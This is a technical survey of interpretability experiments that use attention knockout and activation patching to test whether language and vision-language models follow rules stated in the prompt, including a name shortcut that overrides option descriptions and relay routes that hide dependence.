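A knockout is easier to interpret when a rule and a possible shortcut use different words, because a researcher can hide each one separately. Laya, a model with 421 million parameters, takes a text, a question and several options, and gives each option a probability without generating text. Each option has a short name and a description of when it applies, which makes this possible. In *Deneb-Vritra*, three researchers at Intel used attention knockout to find where the model reads the names and the descriptions.

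An invented example asks which department should handle a customer's message:

- billing: invoices, payments and refunds
- technical: errors and outages
- other: anything else

Each option description works as a condition, even though it isn't written as an if-then sentence. "Technical: errors and outages" means "If the message is about an error or an outage, choose this option", and the message supplies the fact that the condition tests. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, point out that a developer has nowhere else to state such a rule.

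But a message about a wrong invoice also fits the word "billing", whose meaning the model learned in training. The model could therefore match messages to option names without using the descriptions. The researchers call this the name shortcut. It resembles the habit hypothesis because, although the word is in the prompt, the knowledge linking it to invoices is in the weights.

### One answer position per option

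Laya's input is the question, then the options, then the message. Each option consists of a marker token, a name, a colon and a description. An encoder with 28 layers and 16 heads per layer processes this input. It has no causal mask, so the names and descriptions can attend to the message even though it comes last. Two smaller attention layers and a scorer then turn the vector at each marker into a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

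The markers are the model's answer positions. Hiding "dog" in the dog and cat prompt removes the answer itself. Laya, however, returns the option with the highest-scoring marker, so it can still choose "billing" when the marker can't attend to the word "billing".

### Making names and descriptions disagree

When an option's name and description agree, accuracy can't show which one the model uses. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore swaps the descriptions of the two options in 1,200 questions. A model that follows the descriptions should keep choosing the same description, whatever its name. With the names "yes" and "no", Laya switched to the other description in 76.9% of cases. With "0" and "1", it switched in only 6.5%, so the effect came mostly from what the names mean.

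Azizi and colleagues changed the software that writes the options into the input. When they left out the names, Laya's accuracy was the same whichever names the developer had supplied. VON, a similar model, normally receives only the descriptions. When they added names that contradicted the descriptions, its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 22.8%. They did not examine the network's internal workings in either experiment.

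*Deneb-Vritra* uses conflict prompts that move each name onto the next option's description. The example becomes:

- other: invoices, payments and refunds
- billing: errors and outages
- technical: anything else

For a message about a wrong invoice, a model that follows the descriptions now picks the first option, and a model that follows the names picks the second.

The researchers built such prompts from 951 questions with four sets of options: three departments, twelve support topics, five hardware failures and three sentiments. The released version of Laya followed the name in 52.7% of these prompts (95% interval 49.5–55.8%) and the description in 29.8%. Fine-tuning Laya on 2,818 examples raised its accuracy on ordinary prompts from 69.9% to 86.4%, but the fine-tuned version, v1, still followed the name in 58.8% of conflict prompts and the description in 33.1%.

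Name-following rates for v1 ranged from 41.9% for departments to 93.7% for sentiments. Topics are a special case because their descriptions only repeat their names. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) lists topics such as "login", "refund" and "praise". A swapped option might read "login: refund", which pairs one topic's name with another's and contains no rule. Topics make up a quarter of the questions in the knockout experiments.

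### Blocking the names or the descriptions

The main knockouts used v1 and 80 questions from each set, 320 in total. The researchers blocked attention from each marker to the name or the description of its own option, in every head of four consecutive layers, and repeated this at different depths (layers are numbered 0 to 27). They selected parts of the network using the departments and topics, then checked the selection on the failures and sentiments. For v1, these last two sets are "held-out" only in the sense that they played no part in the selection, since v1 had seen both in fine-tuning.

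Blocking the name in layers 14 to 17 cut name-following from 66.9% to 16.2% (12.6–20.7%). When the options had their original names, accuracy was 90.0% with the knockout and 90.3% without it. The table shows the results for the 160 held-out conflict prompts.

| Attention blocked in layers 14–17 | Followed the name | Followed the description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 23.1% |
| Marker to its own name | 19.4% | 77.5% |
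| Marker to its own description | 90.6% | 3.8% |
| Marker to the message | 76.2% | 21.9% |
| Marker to other options | 71.9% | 25.0% |
| Marker to the question | 75.0% | 23.1% |
| Name to its own description | 76.9% | 20.6% |

When attention to the name was blocked, nearly all the answers that had followed the name moved to the correct description. If blocking had only damaged the model, its answers would also have spread across the other options.

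Blocking the description instead raised name-following from 75.0% to 90.6% (85.1–94.2%), so v1 used the descriptions even though it usually followed the names. The markers read names and descriptions in the same layers, and the stronger signal determined the answer.

The last four rows are controls that cut other edges in the same layers. On average, 24.9% of the attention from v1's markers went to the question and 5.4% to their own name. Hiding the question therefore redistributed much more attention than hiding the name, yet it changed nothing, so redistribution probably doesn't explain the effect of hiding the name.

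No control changed name-following on the 320 prompts by more than 5.9 percentage points in any window. When applied to all 28 layers, however, the control that stopped the names and descriptions from attending to other options raised name-following by about 9 points, so the options influence one another to some extent.

### How the message reaches the markers

In one control with the original names, blocking the markers' attention to the message in all 28 layers still left accuracy at 90.3%. The right department depends on the message, so the information must reach the markers another way.

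The most likely relay route is through the options. Their names and descriptions can attend to the message, and the markers can then attend to the options. The markers may instead get the message in the two attention layers after the encoder, where they can attend to it again. Skipping those layers lowered accuracy only to 89.4%, but the encoder's direct route was open in that test. Blocking the direct route and skipping those layers in the same test would show whether the options alone can carry the message.

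If they can, the vector at "billing" may encode both the word's identity and how well it fits the message by layer 14. Simple classifiers could identify an option's name from the marker's vector with at least 90% accuracy as early as layer 0. Blocking the name in layers 14 to 17 leaves that early information in place but removes most of the shortcut. This supports the idea that the vector contains more than the word's identity, because the shortcut apparently depends on information that reaches the markers in those later layers.

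The same may be true of the descriptions. The model may compare "errors and outages" with the message at the description's own tokens, before the marker attends to them. Knocking out attention at the markers would then block the result of testing a condition but not the test itself, as it might in the fact-first version of the dog and cat prompt.

### What ordinary prompts hide

The most useful comparison for testing in-prompt rules is between ordinary prompts and conflict prompts under the same knockouts. These are the results for v1 on the 320 questions, with the edges blocked in all 28 layers.

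| Attention blocked | Ordinary prompts: correct | Conflict prompts: followed the name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 66.9% |
| Marker to its own description | 88.4% | 88.1% |
| Marker to its own name | 90.6% | 3.8% |

Blocking attention to the descriptions raises name-following by about 21 points on the conflict prompts, so the descriptions had been determining many of those answers. On the ordinary prompts, the same knockout lowers accuracy by 1.9 points, and the intervals before and after overlap. A researcher who had only the ordinary prompts would likely conclude, wrongly, that the model doesn't use the text of the rule.

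The ordinary prompts also hide the shortcut of following option names. Blocking the names doesn't change accuracy on these prompts, though it almost eliminates name-following on the conflict prompts. The ordinary prompts hide the dependence in both cases because "billing" and "invoices, payments and refunds" lead to the same option, so either can replace the other. This doesn't require self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a missing one, because both sources were already supplying the answer.

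Removing both the option names and the descriptions shows that v1 depends on them, without putting the two in conflict. On all 951 questions, deleting the descriptions from the text lowered v1's accuracy from 86.4% to 83.8%, and blocking the names in all layers lowered it to 86.3%. Doing both lowered it to 12.7% (10.8–15.0%). This is below the roughly 25% expected from guessing evenly among the options, perhaps because each marker could still attend to the names of the other options.

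The same problem could arise with a rule such as "If the light is red, say stop. If the light is green, say go." A model might say "stop" because it is following the rule or because it associates red lights with stopping. If it could do either, hiding the rule wouldn't change its answer. With "If the light is red, say go", the rule and the association lead to different answers. A model that answers "go" to a red light and changes to "stop" when the rule is hidden must have been using the rule.

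One weakness of conflict prompts is that they are unusual. A model might process "billing: errors and outages" differently because it contradicts itself. Azizi and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could call such a request underspecified, and they rely mainly on neutral names such as A and B, which don't contradict the descriptions. When the Intel researchers replaced the names with letters, v1's accuracy was 85.3%, so the model can use the descriptions when the names provide no information.

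### Layers and heads

The best windows for blocking the name covered layers 14 to 19. Among single layers, blocking layer 16 had the largest effect, reducing name-following by 41.2 points. Blocking layer 13, 17 or 20 alone reduced it by at least 5 points. Blocking the four-layer window reduced it by 50.7 points, so the model reads the name in several layers, with layer 16 the most important.

Before the experiments, the researchers wrote down several predictions, including that blocking the name in layers 0 to 7 would cut name-following by at least 15 points. The actual change was at most 0.6 points. If they had tested only those layers, they would have missed the shortcut.

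They also looked for individual heads that cause the shortcut. Using 80 conflict prompts, they replaced the output of each of the 448 heads in turn with its average. The largest reduction in name-following was 8.8 points (7 prompts), which is within the noise for a sample of that size. The ten most important heads accounted for 29% of the total effect, although they had predicted at least half.

Removing more heads did not isolate the shortcut either. The table compares this method with the knockout by how often the model follows the option name on the held-out conflict prompts and by its accuracy on all 320 ordinary prompts.

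| Intervention | Followed the name | Ordinary prompts: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Top 10 heads removed | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Top 40 heads removed | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Top 80 heads removed | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| Name blocked in layers 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |

The heads that support name-following evidently do other work too, which the knockout leaves largely intact.

### Patching points to the same layers

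The researchers also used activation patching to estimate when the markers read the names. They ran each question with its original names and with swapped names, then copied the vectors of chosen tokens from the original run into the swapped run after one layer. They measured how far this restored the lead of the option with the right description, where 0 means no change and 1 means full restoration. The table gives the results for the held-out questions.

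| Vectors copied | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Restoring the markers at layer 12 does almost nothing to repair the answer, because the markers still attend to the swapped names in later layers. By layer 20 they no longer do, so restoring them repairs the answer and restoring the names has little effect. The change happens around layer 16, which agrees with the knockout results. The figures for restoring names may be a little too low, because the researchers could copy a name only if its replacement had the same number of tokens, which was true of 86% of the options.

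Blocking attention to the descriptions had a large effect, but copying their vectors between runs restored almost nothing at any layer. These results are compatible because the descriptions have the same text in both runs, so their vectors differ only in what they absorb from the changed names. Patching shows that they absorb little, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on the descriptions.

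### Attention weight and causal effect

The researchers also tested whether attention weights could have predicted these results. For each of 13 four-layer windows, they compared the markers' average attention to their own names with the effect of blocking that attention. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.73. The windows overlap, so they provide fewer than 13 independent measurements.

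Across the 448 heads, the correlation between attention to the name and the effect of removing the head was 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.11). Of the two heads with the largest effects, one, in layer 16, gave 71.8% of its attention to the marker's own name, while the other, in layer 15, gave it virtually none. The head with the most attention to the name, 74.8%, was not among the 20 with the largest effects.

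The two correlations aren't directly comparable, because the first uses the effect of blocking edges and the second uses the effect of removing whole heads. A head that never attends from a marker to a name could still support the shortcut, for example by carrying information from the message to the name tokens. Removing that head would then have a large effect that marker attention could not predict. A fairer test would block the edge from marker to name in one head at a time. The existing result still shows that a head's attention to the name poorly predicts its overall importance for the shortcut.

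### Training the model to follow descriptions

Sun and colleagues suggested training models with random option names so that the models would learn to follow the descriptions. The Intel researchers tried several versions of this, adding altered copies of 30% of the multiple-choice training examples. In some copies the names were letters, numbers or random strings, and in others the original names were attached to the wrong descriptions. Name-following on the 951 conflict prompts fell from 58.8% in v1 to 10.9% (9.1–13.1%).

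The misplaced names caused this improvement. A model trained with only the neutral names still followed the name in 51.6% of cases, but one trained with only the misplaced names did so in 6.8%. A plausible reason is that neutral names don't teach the model to ignore names. The model has to use the description when the name is neutral, but it can keep using ordinary names wherever they are available.

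The training worked less well on unfamiliar options. In another pair of models, trained without the failure and sentiment questions, the altered examples reduced name-following from 53.7% to 9.2% on the option sets in the training data, and from 68.2% to 27.3% on the two unfamiliar sets.

The knockouts show that the retrained model kept the shortcut. When the researchers blocked attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, name-following on the 320 prompts rose from 11.2% to 55.9% (50.5–61.3%). The model could still read the names in the usual way, but the descriptions normally influenced it more. A model that passes a conflict test may therefore still have the shortcut and could return to it if the rule were missing or hard to read.

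### Whether the result applies to other models

All five models in the knockout experiments are versions of Laya, so their similar results don't show that other networks read options at similar layer depths. Laya also lacks a causal mask, which matters because a standard language model that reads the descriptions first can't compare them with the message until it reaches the message.

The questions are artificial too. One language model wrote the texts and labelled them in a separate pass, and the researchers discarded any text whose label didn't match the intended one. A different model agreed with 94–99% of the labels, depending on the set. The inputs were also short, averaging 101 tokens. In two-thirds of the encoder's layers, a token could attend to at most 64 tokens on either side, so in a long input those layers could not directly connect words more than 64 tokens apart.

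The researchers based their predictions on the input format and on earlier findings about similar encoders, but nine of the twelve they could score were wrong. Such findings therefore seem unreliable for predicting where the next model will read its rules.

Behavioural studies give mixed evidence on whether language models take the same shortcut. Azizi and colleagues tested several models on PolicyBench, a set of routing questions in which only the option descriptions state the rule. Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.9% with the meaningful option names "escalate" and "hold", and 90.9% with the names A and B. But *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) found that models generally followed the definitions in the prompt when these conflicted with what the models had learned.

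PolicyBench would also be a better test for the knockouts than the four option sets in *Deneb-Vritra*. PolicyBench's descriptions state explicit conditions, some of which combine several facts or contain a negation, and a model can't work out the right answer from the option names alone.

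## A question placed before or after an image

Unlike Laya, most language models have a causal mask, so the order of a prompt determines which tokens can attend to which. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan and colleagues tested the effect of this order in vision-language models, which also accept images. They put a question before or after an image, then blocked the answer position's attention to the question. Blocking it lowered accuracy only when the question came after the image.

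Like a conditional rule, a question specifies how the model should use the other information in the prompt. "Is the adult chasing the child?" makes one answer correct for a given image, as the rules in the dog and cat prompt make one word correct for a given colour. The image corresponds to the fact about the light, so putting the question before the image resembles the rule-first version of the dog and cat prompt, and putting it after resembles the fact-first version. Unlike a conditional rule, a question has no consequent, so hiding it doesn't hide the answer.

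### The experiment

The main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, turned each image into about 2,300 tokens in a sample of prompts, compared with about 65 for the system message and question together. When the question comes first, all the image tokens come between it and the answer.

The order affected accuracy even without a knockout. The NaturalBench benchmark groups image-question pairs in fours, and Qwen3-VL-8B got all four right in 27.0% of groups with the question first and 35.1% with the question last. Three of the other four models had a similar or larger gap, and Gemma-3-27B had none. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (Gupta and Gandelsman, 2026) independently found the same effect. On MMStar, a benchmark of questions that require the image, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 44.9% with the question first and 63.9% with the image first.

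For the knockout, Abhinandan and colleagues used 250 yes/no pairs, chosen without regard to whether the model answered them correctly. In all 36 text layers, they blocked attention from the answer position to the question, the image or a random stretch of text of equal size. The table shows the accuracy without a knockout and the change under each knockout.

| Hidden from the answer position | Question first | Question last |
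|---|---|---|
| Nothing (accuracy) | 0.576 | 0.588 |
| Question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| Image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text | +0.004 | −0.008 |

The drop of 0.056 has a 95% interval of 0.020 to 0.096, and the drop of 0.096 has a 95% interval of 0.040 to 0.152. The effects of hiding the question and of hiding the image each differed significantly between the two orders.

These drops equal net losses of 14 and 24 correct answers out of 250. Before anything was hidden, the model was only slightly more accurate than guessing, which scores 0.5 if "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. Hiding the question when it came last reduced accuracy from 0.588 to 0.532, which removed almost two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. Hiding the image when the question came first reduced accuracy from 0.576 to 0.480, which removed the entire advantage.

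The low starting accuracy is also a weakness of the experiment. On all of NaturalBench, the same model answered 75.3% of individual pairs correctly with the question first and 79.2% with it last. The 250 pairs were apparently much harder, and the model might use the question differently when it can answer well.

The random text is a reasonable control for hiding the question, but no text in these prompts was long enough to serve as a control for hiding the image. Hiding the image did no harm when the question came last, so blocking that many tokens is not damaging in itself. This is only a partial control because the answer position attended to the image more when the question came first. In a separate set of 150 pairs, that attention peaked at 23.7% with the question first and 9.4% with the question last, so the knockout probably redistributed more attention when the question came first.

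### Why hiding the earlier part did nothing

Whether the question or the image came first, hiding the first part made almost no difference. The model presumably needs both, so attention had probably already copied information from the first part into the second, and the model used it from there.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that when the image came before the question in LLaVA-1.5-13B's prompt, information passed from the image to the question's tokens, and from them to the last position. They blocked attention between chosen sets of tokens, nine layers at a time. On most types of question, hiding the image from the last position hardly changed the probability of the correct answer. Hiding the image from the question's tokens in the lowest layers cut that probability by about 60% on average, and hiding the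 question from the last position cut it by up to about 30%.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, report a similar result for Qwen3-VL-4B. They asked the model where one object in a photograph was relative to another. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they hid the image from the last token, and by 34.9 points when they hid it from the other text tokens.

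When the question comes first, the image tokens can attend to it in the same way. Hiding the image tokens from the answer position then removes both the image and any information those tokens carry from the question. The drop of 0.096 shows that the answer position needed to attend to the image tokens, but some of the information it got from them may have come from the question.

Abhinandan and colleagues tested whether a question placed first changes the vectors of the image tokens, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. At layer 18, the average similarity to the vectors for the image alone was 0.91 with the question last and 0.86 with the question first. With the question last, the causal mask prevented the image tokens from attending to the question, so the drop from 1 to 0.91 came from the system message, which preceded the image.

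They also asked two questions about one picture of a living room, one about the sport on television and one about the cat. With the image first, the image vectors were identical for both questions, as the mask guarantees. With the question first, the similarity between them fell to 0.825 by the last layer. However, the shifts the two questions caused were 92–96% the same, so most of the change reflected the presence of a question rather than its content. The change also wasn't concentrated on the television or the cat.

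Some evidence suggests that the question's content has an effect too. In three examples from *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), a second copy of an image attended more to the relevant regions of the first copy when the question was placed between them. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence, because Qwen3-VL-8B could hardly have answered 75.3% of NaturalBench pairs correctly with the question first if the question's content had not affected its answers.

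### A relay route, step by step

The same thing can happen with text alone. Take the prompt "If the light is red, say dog. If the light is green, say cat. The light is red. Answer:" and suppose a researcher stops the final colon from attending to "dog" in every layer. Information about "dog" could still reach the colon like this (the layer numbers are invented):

1. In layer 5, the full stop after "dog" attends to "dog". The head writes information about the word into the full stop's residual stream.
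2. The information stays there through the next few layers.
3. In layer 12, the colon attends to the full stop and picks up the information about "dog".

The researcher blocked neither of the two edges in this path. The full stop is also only one of 16 tokens between "dog" and the colon, if each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, and any of them could act as the relay. Information could also pass through several of them in turn, so a model with enough layers has 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 possible sequences of relay tokens.

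Many weak relays can carry more than the direct edge. Suppose each of the 16 tokens puts 10% of its attention on "dog" in one layer, and the colon puts 5% of its attention on each of those tokens in a later layer. If we ignore how the heads transform the vectors, each relay passes on 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the information, and all 16 together pass on 0.08, which is more than a direct edge with a weight of 0.05 would pass on.

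### What it takes to close the relays

The researcher could close these routes at either end, but both options remove more than the word "dog".

| Edges blocked in every layer | Routes still open from "dog" to the colon | What else the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| From the colon to "dog" | All the relays | Nothing |
| From the colon to "dog" and the 16 tokens after it | None | The colon can't read the second rule or the fact |
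| From all 17 later tokens to "dog" | None | The tokens in between can't use "dog" when the model processes them |

The second option makes the task impossible because no information about the light's colour can reach the colon. The third lets that information through, but it may also block the rule-following process. If the fact tokens retrieve "dog" from the first rule and pass it to the colon, the model applies the rule through that relay, and the knockout would stop it along with any incidental leak.

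An experiment in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) shows how much the choice of which tokens to block can matter. The model has to answer with a letter after a colon, using information from an earlier token that names a shape. The model kept 90.6% of its answers when only the tokens between the shape token and the colon were blocked from attending to the shape token, but only 25.3% when all later tokens were blocked. In a control that hid the token before the shape token instead, it kept 99.9%. The information evidently reached the colon directly as well as through the tokens in between.

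In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, a wider knockout of the image that closed the relays lowered accuracy by 0.204, to 0.372, when the question came first. Guessing on balanced yes/no questions would score about 0.5, so the knockout seems to have pushed some answers in the wrong direction as well as removing information. Abhinandan and colleagues treat this result only as supporting evidence.

A wide knockout also has to start early enough. In *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) gave models an instruction to translate and five worked examples. They hid both from all later tokens, starting at a chosen layer and continuing to the last. For French to English in LLaMA-7B, hiding them made little difference if it started after about layer 14 of 32. By then, the tokens of the sentence to be translated apparently carried the task information.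 A knockout that began at layer 20 would have suggested that the model didn't need its instructions.

A model can use either copy of a repeated instruction. When Abhinandan and colleagues put the question both before and after the image, Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.0% of NaturalBench groups right, about the same as when the question came only after the image. A researcher who hid only one copy would leave the other available, and the same is true of a rule that appears in both a system message and the user's request.

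An experiment can also test a relay while leaving the direct route open. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) used prompts with several questions about one image. It blocked the earlier questions from attending to the image but let the current question attend to both the image and the earlier questions. Accuracy fell in all 14 models, by 1.77 percentage points overall. The equivalent test for the dog and cat prompt would hide "dog" from the 16 tokens between it and the colon, but not from the colon itself. If this made "dog" less likely, those tokens were probably helping to carry the word or apply the rule.

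### What an unchanged answer permits

If blocking attention from the answer position to an instruction has no effect, the model did not need to attend directly to the instruction from that position on those prompts. Tokens between the instruction and the answer may still have carried the instruction's influence.

Despite this result, the model may normally use the direct edge. Salazar and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B to identify coloured shapes, then replaced the vectors of the text tokens with those from a run on a different image. None of the 200 answers followed the replacement vectors, so the model was reading the image tokens directly. Yet accuracy did not change when they blocked that direct read, so the model could evidently get the answer from the text tokens instead.

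Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* that an average change of zero can also hide changes in individual answers. The change of +0.004 in the question-first prompts is a net gain of one correct answer. The knockout might have corrected one answer and changed no others, or corrected ten and spoiled nine. Reporting how many answers it corrected and how many it spoiled would show how many depended on the edge.

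Osaka and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-VL-32B could count objects without attending to the image while it answered, as long as the question's tokens had been able to attend to the image. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the same restriction lowered its accuracy. Similarly, a model that can give a one-word answer without attending back to a rule may still need to attend to it when it reasons at length.

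## Testing a condition and choosing an answer in conditional rules

Hiding the satisfied consequent can show that an answer depends on that word, but not whether the model tested the condition first. *Test, then Route*, by Luxshan Thavarasa and Sivasuthan Sukumar, separates testing the condition from choosing the answer in rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt contains the rule, followed by eight worked examples ("Number: 0 Output: cat") and a new number for which the model must give the output.

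The researchers used activation patching instead of blocking tokens. They copied the vector at the last token from a run on one prompt into a run on a second prompt, then checked whether the new answer followed the truth of the condition or the word that the first prompt called for.

### Replacing information instead of removing it

An ablation removes information, while a patch replaces it with information from another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's internal states record that the text is in English, that it is about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Removing a state could damage any of this information, but replacing it with the corresponding state from a run on "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

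A patch can detect only what differs between the two prompts, which is why one of the patches by Chen and colleagues could not have had any effect. For example, if the prompts differ only in the number, a patch at "dog" could not show that the model needs that word, but a knockout could.

The two methods can also give different results for a single component. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for a simplified model whose components add their contributions to a score. In this example, adapted from his proof, two heads contribute to the lead of "dog" over "cat".

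| Run | Head 1 | Head 2 | Lead of "dog" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | dog |
| Green light | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | cat |
| Red light, head 1 removed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | dog |
| Red light, head 1 copied from the green-light run | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | cat |

Patching changes the score by the difference between the head's contributions in the two runs (1.5), while ablation changes it by the head's contribution in one run (0.5). The results are therefore consistent even if patching changes the answer and ablation does not.

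### Four prompts that separate the condition from the answer

The base prompt has the original rule and a number above 5, such as 7, so the condition is true and the answer is "dog". Thavarasa and Sukumar wrote three variants of it. One changes the number so that the condition is false, one swaps the two answer words in the rule, and one does both. They copied the last token's vector from each variant into the base run after a single layer, and repeated this for every layer.

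In the layers after the patch, the last token can still attend to the original rule. If the copied vector carries only the truth value, the model should apply the original rule to that value. If the vector already carries the answer word, the model should output that word.

| Vector copied from | Condition there | Answer there | Prediction if it carries the truth value | Prediction if it carries the answer word |
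|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Both changed | false | dog | cat | dog |

Changing the number changes the truth value and the answer together, so it can't distinguish the two possibilities. The other two variants can, because their truth value and answer word disagree under the original rule. The last row is the clearest test because the correct answer is "dog" in both the base prompt and the variant, yet a vector that carries only "false" should make the model say "cat".

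### The measures and the advance criteria

The flip rate is how often a patch changes which of the two words is more likely. A flip counts only if the two words together keep at least 30% of the probability, which is meant to exclude patches that wreck the output. With this threshold, random vectors of matching length flipped about 2% of answers, and vectors from unrelated prompts flipped about 4%.

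The second measure, recovery, has the same form as the score that Hong and colleagues used for their logic prompts:

R = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_donor − LD_base)

LD is the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "cat", and the donor is the prompt that supplies the vector.

Thavarasa and Sukumar fixed these criteria before running the main experiment:

- The model must answer at least 85% of the base prompts correctly.
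- Only items for which the model answers all four prompts correctly count.
- The layer to judge is the one where the changed number flips the most answers.
- In that layer, the variant with both changes must flip at least 60% of answers, and the swapped rule at most 20%.

### Where the truth value gives way to the answer word

The experiment covered three models in six languages. The rule and the examples were translated, but the numbers and answer words were left unchanged. Seventeen of the 18 combinations of model and language met the criteria. In the selected layers, the changed number flipped 96–100% of answers, while the swapped rule flipped 0–2%.

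The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where the variant with both changes flipped 57% of answers in the selected layer. The rule for selecting the layer probably caused this. It picks the layer where changing the number has the largest effect, and that change should flip the answer whether the vector carries the truth value or the word. In Qwen, the effect stays close to its maximum across several layers, so tiny differences decide which layer is selected. The Tamil prompts passed two layers earlier, but Thavarasa and Sukumar still counted the case as a failure.

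The change from truth value to answer word is sharpest in Gemma-3-4B. With English prompts, the swapped rule flipped no answers in layers 20 to 22, while the variant with both changes flipped 97–100%. In layer 23, the swapped rule flipped 99% and the variant with both changes flipped none. The last token's vector therefore behaves as if it carries the truth value up to layer 22 and the answer word from layer 23.

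| Model | Number of layers | Truth value clearest in layer | Answer word from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 21–22 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 27 | 29–35, depending on the language |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 23 | 30 |

The change is more gradual in the other two models. Between the layers in the last two columns, the variant with both changes flips fewer answers, but the changed number still flips most of them.

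The boundary in Gemma-3-4B stayed between layers 22 and 23 when the researchers used the answers "block" and "allow" or "flag" and "approve", two-token answers, or a rule with three possible outputs. They also tried other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel or whether a number is in the set {2, 3, 5, 7}. For these they reported only the effect of changing the input, which can't separate the truth value from the answer word. For "greater than 3" and "greater than 7", that effect peaked in layers 27 and 29, well past where the main experiment found the answer word. These results are weaker evidence that the model separates the two steps for every kind of condition.

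### A truth value or just a number?

The vector in layers 20 to 22 might carry the number itself instead of the result of testing it. If it carried "3", the later layers could compare 3 with 5 and reach the same answer, and all three patches would have the same effects as if it carried "false".

Thavarasa and Sukumar offer two pieces of evidence against this. When they patched the vector at the number's own position, the effect was strongest in layers 14 and 15 (flip rates of 0.83 and 0.75) and disappeared by layer 20. So the information had left that position by then, but this doesn't show what form it was in when it left. They also patched the last token along a single direction learned for the truth value, which gave a recovery of 0.67, compared with 0.03 for a random direction. But a direction that represents the number's size would also separate numbers above 5 from numbers below it.

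They acknowledge that they didn't patch between rules with different thresholds, which would show whether the vector carries the result of the test or the number itself. For example, a researcher could take the vector from a prompt with the number 6 and the condition "greater than 5", which is true, and patch it into a prompt with the number 2 and the condition "greater than 7", which is false. A vector that carries "true" would change the answer to "dog", while a vector that carries "6" would leave it as "cat", because 6 is not greater than 7.

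### A learned subspace that works for one pair of words

The researchers then looked for a separate part of the vector that controls how the model turns a truth value into a word. They used a version of distributed alignment search. As *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) explains, this method searches for a subspace, a small set of directions, that changes the output in the predicted way when copied from one input to another. If the columns of the matrix Q are k perpendicular directions of length 1, the patched vector is:

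h_patched = h_base + QQᵀ(h_donor − h_base)

Training adjusts Q but not the model. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patched runs that give the predicted answer.

In each model, Thavarasa and Sukumar trained Q on 48 prompts with "dog" and "cat", in the layer where the vector starts to follow the answer word. On 32 new prompts with the same words, accuracy was 100% in all three models, even with a single direction. On prompts with "fox" and "owl", the same subspace flipped at most 1.3% of answers in Gemma-3-4B and essentially none in the other two models.

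A general variable such as "the condition leads to the first word" should have worked for both pairs of answer words. A direction that only makes "cat" more likely and "dog" less likely would work for that pair but not the other. A further test in Gemma-3-4B supports this word-specific explanation. The subspace learned from English prompts flipped 97–100% of answers when the rule was in Tamil and 99% when it was in Chinese, where the answer words were still "dog" and "cat".

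Training on one pair of words does little to favour a variable that many pairs share, so the researchers also trained a subspace on "dog/cat" and "block/allow" together. It worked perfectly for both pairs but flipped at most 1% of answers for "fox/owl". For "flag/approve" it flipped between 0% and 46%, depending on the number of directions. They attribute the partial success on "flag/approve" to the similar meanings of "flag" and "block" and of "approve" and "allow". Two pairs may still be too few, since one direction can favour both "cat" and "allow" without representing anything more general.

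They also describe the learned direction in the Gemma models as largely the direction that separates the answer words at the output, but "largely" is a little too strong. The cosine similarity between the two was at most 0.39, so the output direction accounts for at most about 15% of the learned direction's squared length. In Qwen3-8B, the two directions were almost unrelated.

### Why the transfer check matters

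Without the second pair of words, the perfect score would have looked like proof of a general routing mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a learned subspace can also change the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a vector has two entries, and only the second affects the output. The vector is (−1, 0) for one prompt and (1, 0) for another, so copying the whole vector from the second prompt into the first doesn't change the output. But copying only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 produces (0, 1), which changes the output because the second entry now has a value that it had in neither prompt.

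Makelov and colleagues argue that patches to the residual stream, which Thavarasa and Sukumar used, are less prone to this problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, but they used non-linear maps, and the problem doesn't arise when the maps have to be linear. So neither result suggests that the dog and cat direction is an artefact. The more likely mistake is to treat a real effect on two particular words as a general mechanism.

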